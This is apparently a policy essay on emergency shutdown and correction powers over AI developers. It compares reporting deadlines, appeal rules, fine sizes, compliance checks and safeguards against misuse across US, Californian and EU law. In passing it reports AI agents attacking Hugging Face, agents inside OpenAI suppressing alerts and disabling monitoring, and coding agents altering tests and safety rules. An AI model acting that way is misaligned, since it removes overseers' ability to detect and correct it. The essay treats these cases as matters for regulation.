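A regulator can order a software company to correct its credit model by a set date, but the company may appeal, pay the fine and carry on, or report a correction it never made. A shutdown order leaves less time to deal with these problems. Officials need to learn of the danger early, and the company has to obey the order while it appeals. The penalty for disobeying has to be greater than what the company would lose by complying, and someone has to check that it complied. A government could also use these powers to ruin a company it dislikes.

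### How soon officials hear of an incident

The deadlines for telling the authorities about an incident range from one day to fifteen:

| Law or proposal | Deadline for the company's report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| California's November report, a proposal | 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
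| AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

CalMatters reported the 48-hour proposal. The 24-hour limit appears in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article about the same plan in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts to run. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, so a deadline counted from 20 July would have changed nothing. But an alert had already led its staff to a suspicious evaluation on 27 June. If that had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 29 June under a 48-hour limit, twelve days before the attack. Under a 15-day limit, it could have waited until 12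 July, the second day of the attack.

The incident probably would not have been reportable. The federal bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and CalMatters reports that SB 53 sets a high bar for what companies must report; nobody had died or been hurt. The definition of an incident may therefore matter more than the reporting deadline, and Newsom has asked for a definition that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

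*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains that California's SB 53 relies on developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and decide how officials will sort the incident reports. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, an office would receive about 15 reports a week and could read them all, but it might receive thousands a day if companies had to report every coding agent that altered a test.

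Reports written within 48 hours will often be wrong. On 17 July, OpenAI was still asking Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, deals with this by requiring a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A similar rule for AI would let a company send a two-line warning on the first day without explaining the cause.

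SB 53 also lets members of the public, not only companies, report possible incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects whistleblowers (Governor of California, 2025). Hugging Face could have reported the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. If the office had also received a report of OpenAI's June alert, it might have connected the two sooner. The November report's proposals would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

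Under the federal bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would receive the reports, issue the orders and impose the fines. In California, reports go to the emergency office, and penalties are left to the attorney general. Pilots were more willing to report mistakes to NASA than to the agency that could suspend their licences, which favours California's arrangement. But the emergency office may share reports with other state agencies, so a developer has less protection than a pilot.

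### Obeying first and appealing later

The bill in the US House of Representatives gives a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an emergency order. The order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. A company could therefore lose its first appeal within a week without being told why.

The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The court has no deadline for its decision. The bill doesn't mention a stay, but federal courts can generally grant one if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, after weighing the public interest.

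California's proposed shutdown orders would take effect at once, though UA.News reports that a developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. By contrast, under the state's report, a company could contest an ordinary correction order before having to comply.

The difference makes sense if delay costs more in one case than in the other. An order should take effect during the appeal when

πD > (1 − π)W

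Here π is the chance that the order is right, D is the damage the model would do during the appeal, and W is the loss from obeying the order if it is wrong.

| Order (invented figures for a 60-day appeal) | D | W | Obey first if the chance that the order is right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down a model that is attacking hospitals | $500 million | $100 million | 17% |
| Retrain the credit model | $3 million | $12 million | 80% |
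| Have loan officers review the affected rejections | $3 million | $0.3 million | 9% |

The last two rows are both correction orders, but only the retraining should normally wait for the court's decision. The review by loan officers should start immediately, because it costs little and the bank can end it the day it wins in court.

A company with one product also has good reason to object to immediate shutdowns. It may not survive 60 days without revenue, and winning in court would not bring its customers back. In an ordinary American lawsuit, a private party that obtains a preliminary injunction must usually provide security, which can compensate the other side if the injunction was wrong, but the federal government is exempt. Compensating companies for mistaken shutdowns would be fairer to them, though officials worried about the expense might hesitate in a real emergency.

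If companies can postpone every correction by appealing, they will appeal often, and the delays would harm rejected applicants. Officials might then order a shutdown until the company makes the correction, much as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023. If only shutdowns took effect immediately, officials would therefore be encouraged to choose the harsher measure. It would be better to decide case by case whether a measure takes effect during an appeal, according to how urgent it is and whether the company could reverse it.

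### Whether the fines are large enough

The bill caps fines at $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations, such as filing an incident report late. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion.

| | OpenAI, at $70 billion a year | A company at the bill's $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
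| Average revenue per day | $192 million | $1.4 million |
| The bill's maximum of $20 million a day | About a tenth of a day's revenue | About 15 times a day's revenue |
| The EU AI Act's maximum, 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue | €15 million, or roughly 12 days' revenue |

The bill's fine would ruin the smallest company it covers, but one of the largest could bear it. After 25 days, the smallest company would owe $500 million, its entire annual revenue. A larger fine would not deter that company much more, because it could not pay the extra amount.

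Daily revenue overstates what OpenAI would gain by defying an order, because one model brings in only part of that revenue and is expensive to run. Suppose 30% of revenue depends on the model and half of that goes on running it. OpenAI would then gain $192 million × 0.3 × 0.5, or about $29 million a day, which is still more than the fine. If customers would accept an older model and only 15% of revenue is at stake, the gain is about $14 million a day. The fine is then large enough only if the company thinks it has at least a 72% chance of having to pay. Damage to its reputation also counts against defiance in the compliance condition, but a lead over its rivals might be worth more to the company than this month's sales.

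The Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine. A company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe up to $600 million, but it might expect to negotiate a lower sum.

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models for refusing a measure such as a recall, withholding information, giving incorrect information or denying access to a model. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

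Article 101 bases the maximum fine on the previous financial year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If OpenAI's turnover last year was a third of its current rate, the maximum would be about $700 million, or less than four days' current revenue. The article also provides no daily penalty for continued defiance. The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, allows penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, which would be about $9.6 million a day at OpenAI's reported rate.

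SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in less than eight minutes. A fine tied to revenue from the model involved would suit companies of any size. American export law is closer to this, since it allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. It also allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalties. Anthropic withdrew its models within five hours of an export order in June, though that doesn't show whether it feared prison, fines or a longer fight with the government.

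### Injunctions and lost markets

If a company would rather pay penalties than comply, the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to take it to federal district court. The court could issue an injunction, and defying it would be contempt. A judge can raise contempt fines until the company complies, and can jail people who refuse.

Even so, contempt can take years to establish. In April 2025, a federal judge in California found that Apple had wilfully violated a 2021 injunction about App Store payments, and referred the company to prosecutors. Apple had continued to collect commissions in the meantime. A court would presumably move faster against a dangerous AI model, but a company could still dispute whether the injunction covered a new version.

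Losing a market can cost more than a fine. Suppose OpenAI earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, or about $38 million a day. If a recall kept its models out of the EU, the lost revenue would exceed the $2.1 billion maximum fine under Article 101 after 55 days. That would give the company a good reason to correct them, but European customers would lose the service in the meantime.

### California's suit against OpenAI

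California has no shutdown law, so its suit against OpenAI relies on older laws. It seeks court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The civil penalties depend on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* names two, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about three minutes. If it counted a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled about safety, the total could reach $5 billion. There is precedent for a large count. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

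An advantage of making a company give up its profits is that the sanction grows with the gain. But the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing, and research that has not yet led to a product may have earned nothing. The changes a judge could order would probably do more to prevent another attack than taking the money.

The suit also shows how hard it can be to get information from a developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the complaint, the company replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 losses of control. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

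OpenAI says it has been transparent. It published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. No court has tested either account, but if the state's is right, the state had to sue to ask questions that a duty to report would have answered in July.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has another way to deal with missing evidence. Bauer notes that the directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, requires companies to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, though the company can rebut the presumption. The directive concerns compensation claims, so it would not help a regulator stop a model. But a similar presumption in a shutdown law could make withholding test results riskier for developers.

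### Checking that the company obeyed

After an emergency order, the House bill requires the company to notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify its compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or other forensic work.

An official can easily check whether a model is still available to the public by opening several accounts and trying to use it. Copies inside the company are much harder to find. When OpenAI shut down its research models in July, it missed one version for six days, so a confirmation during that time would have been false, even though the company believed it. If one copy is running on one of 200 groups of servers and inspectors check 20 at random, they have a 10% chance of finding it.

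The company's own data may also be unreliable. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Inspectors should therefore compare the company's records with a source outside its control, such as a cloud host's record of which machines were busy.

Under the California plan described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models. Al Bayan reports that companies would draw up these procedures with their cloud providers, and that they would cover training runs and autonomous agents as well as public access. This could help because the providers would know before an emergency which machines to check.

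Judging whether a company could obey a future order is harder than judging whether it obeyed the last one. A shutdown plan can look complete and still fail, so an unannounced drill would reveal more, such as how long staff take to stop a harmless test copy of the AI system.

A clause in the House bill could undermine its penalties. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose off switch failed and left a dangerous model running for a month, for which it might otherwise owe $600 million. The clause is reasonable for a defect like a missing page in a report, but Congress should exclude violations of emergency orders from it.

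### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label threatened to exclude Anthropic's products from all defence contracting and put hundreds of millions of dollars in existing contracts at risk, according to *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

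On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for speech the First Amendment protects, misread the statute and failed to follow the required procedures. She wrote that invoking national security without substance was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She suspended her ruling for seven days so the Justice Department could appeal. A related suit was still pending in Washington in early September.

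The case shows that a government may use a security power against an AI developer for reasons unrelated to the danger, and that a developer with good lawyers can win. A smaller company might have accepted the military's terms. The case concerned military purchasing rather than a power to shut down models, and it does not show that the June export order against the same company was retaliation.

### Safeguards against misuse

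The ruling suggests several safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act and California's report contain some of them:

| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Four kinds of incident | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control |
| Written reasons | To Congress, but not expressly to the company | Officials need evidence, which a court could ask to see |
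| Expiry | None | The order ends once the imminent danger has passed |
| Independent review | A federal appeals court, if the company asks | A court, if the company asks |
| Account to the public or legislature | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Investigation by the emergency services office after each order |

**Published criteria** let a judge compare an official's action with the law, as Judge Lin did when she found that the Pentagon had misread its statute. They also let companies check whether officials treat them alike. Faegre Drinker reports that the White House said it had completed a benchmark for deciding which frontier models an executive order covers, but did not disclose the benchmark's contents or who had reviewed them. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass the test, but officials could publish the standard and keep only the test questions secret.

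Written reasons are most useful if the official has to give them with the order. An official who can wait months to explain the danger has time to find a better explanation than the real one. If some of the evidence is classified, a judge could read it in private while the company gets a summary.

An expiry date on a shutdown order makes the government justify the order again if it wants to keep it in force. In federal court, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time. A shutdown order could work the same way. To keep a company from simply waiting for the order to lapse, officials could renew it by showing that the danger remains. Under the House bill, an order lasts until somebody withdraws it, so a model can stay offline just because an official does nothing.

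Independent review is the most important safeguard because someone has to enforce the others. Lin found that the Pentagon had not followed the procedures that already applied to it. The bill sends the first appeal to the Secretary who issued the order, and that Secretary is unlikely to review it impartially. A stronger rule would require a judge to confirm every shutdown within a few days, even if the company were too frightened to appeal.

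**Reports to the legislature** can reveal a pattern that no single case shows, such as a series of orders against companies that have criticised the government. The bill requires a report on each order but sets no deadline. It also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but journalists and researchers would depend largely on what Congress chose to publish.

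A second government can also review a decision. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) describes a California order directing the state's chief information security officer to review federal designations. Many people took the order as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Such a review protects a company's sales to California but not its military contracts. California's officials have political interests too, since Newsom is expected to run for president and often attacks Trump's AI policy. The state's own shutdown power would need the same safeguards.

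These safeguards could also help officials get information, because a developer that fears retaliation will be slower to report an incident to the department that could shut it down.

### Free speech

Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic said about its own product but left open whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, though other courts may disagree.

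If a shutdown restricts speech, the House bill may give too little protection. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a system that required a censor's approval for films. It held that the censor must quickly go to court and bear the burden of proof, and that the court must decide promptly. Under the bill, the company has to go to court, and the court has no deadline. Supporters could answer that a model attacking hospitals is not like a film, and that officials would be responding to what it does. That is convincing for an attack, but less so for a jailbreak, where the danger lies in the information the model gives people.

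One of the bill's milder measures may threaten speech more than a full shutdown would. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, and an emergency order could require such suspensions. Suppose a coding agent has altered a safety rule without permission, which counts as an incident. An official might use that incident to make the company suspend a journalist who publishes jailbreaks. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a court would probably reject it. But the bill gives only the company a right to petition, and the company may not want a dispute with the government over one customer. Congress could let suspended users appeal and limit the power to accounts involved in the incident.

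### Customers abroad

A Canadian hospital or a German bank that uses an American model has even less say. It can't vote for the officials who might shut the model down, and under the House bill it couldn't petition them either. It would at least learn of the order through the duty to notify users, but only after the Secretary had issued it.

Dependence on a few suppliers makes this worse. In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that disruption could spread between countries through technology providers that many institutions share. Faegre Drinker reports that he was mainly concerned about cyberattacks, but a sudden shutdown could spread the same way if banks in several countries relied on one model to detect fraud.

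Foreign customers who fear that an American official will shut down their AI systems by mistake can move to open-weight models on their own machines. No developer could then switch off their copies, even if the model turned out to be dangerous. If officials used the shutdown power too readily, they would end up with fewer systems they could stop.

Foreign dependence can also be a reason to act quickly, because a model that attacks payment networks endangers banks everywhere. A shutdown law could require officials, before they issue an order, to ask which essential services abroad use the model and to warn the regulators there. If the danger allows time, those services could have a few days to move to a backup while the company blocks everyone else. If not, they should at least be able to ask the court for an exception after the model has gone offline.
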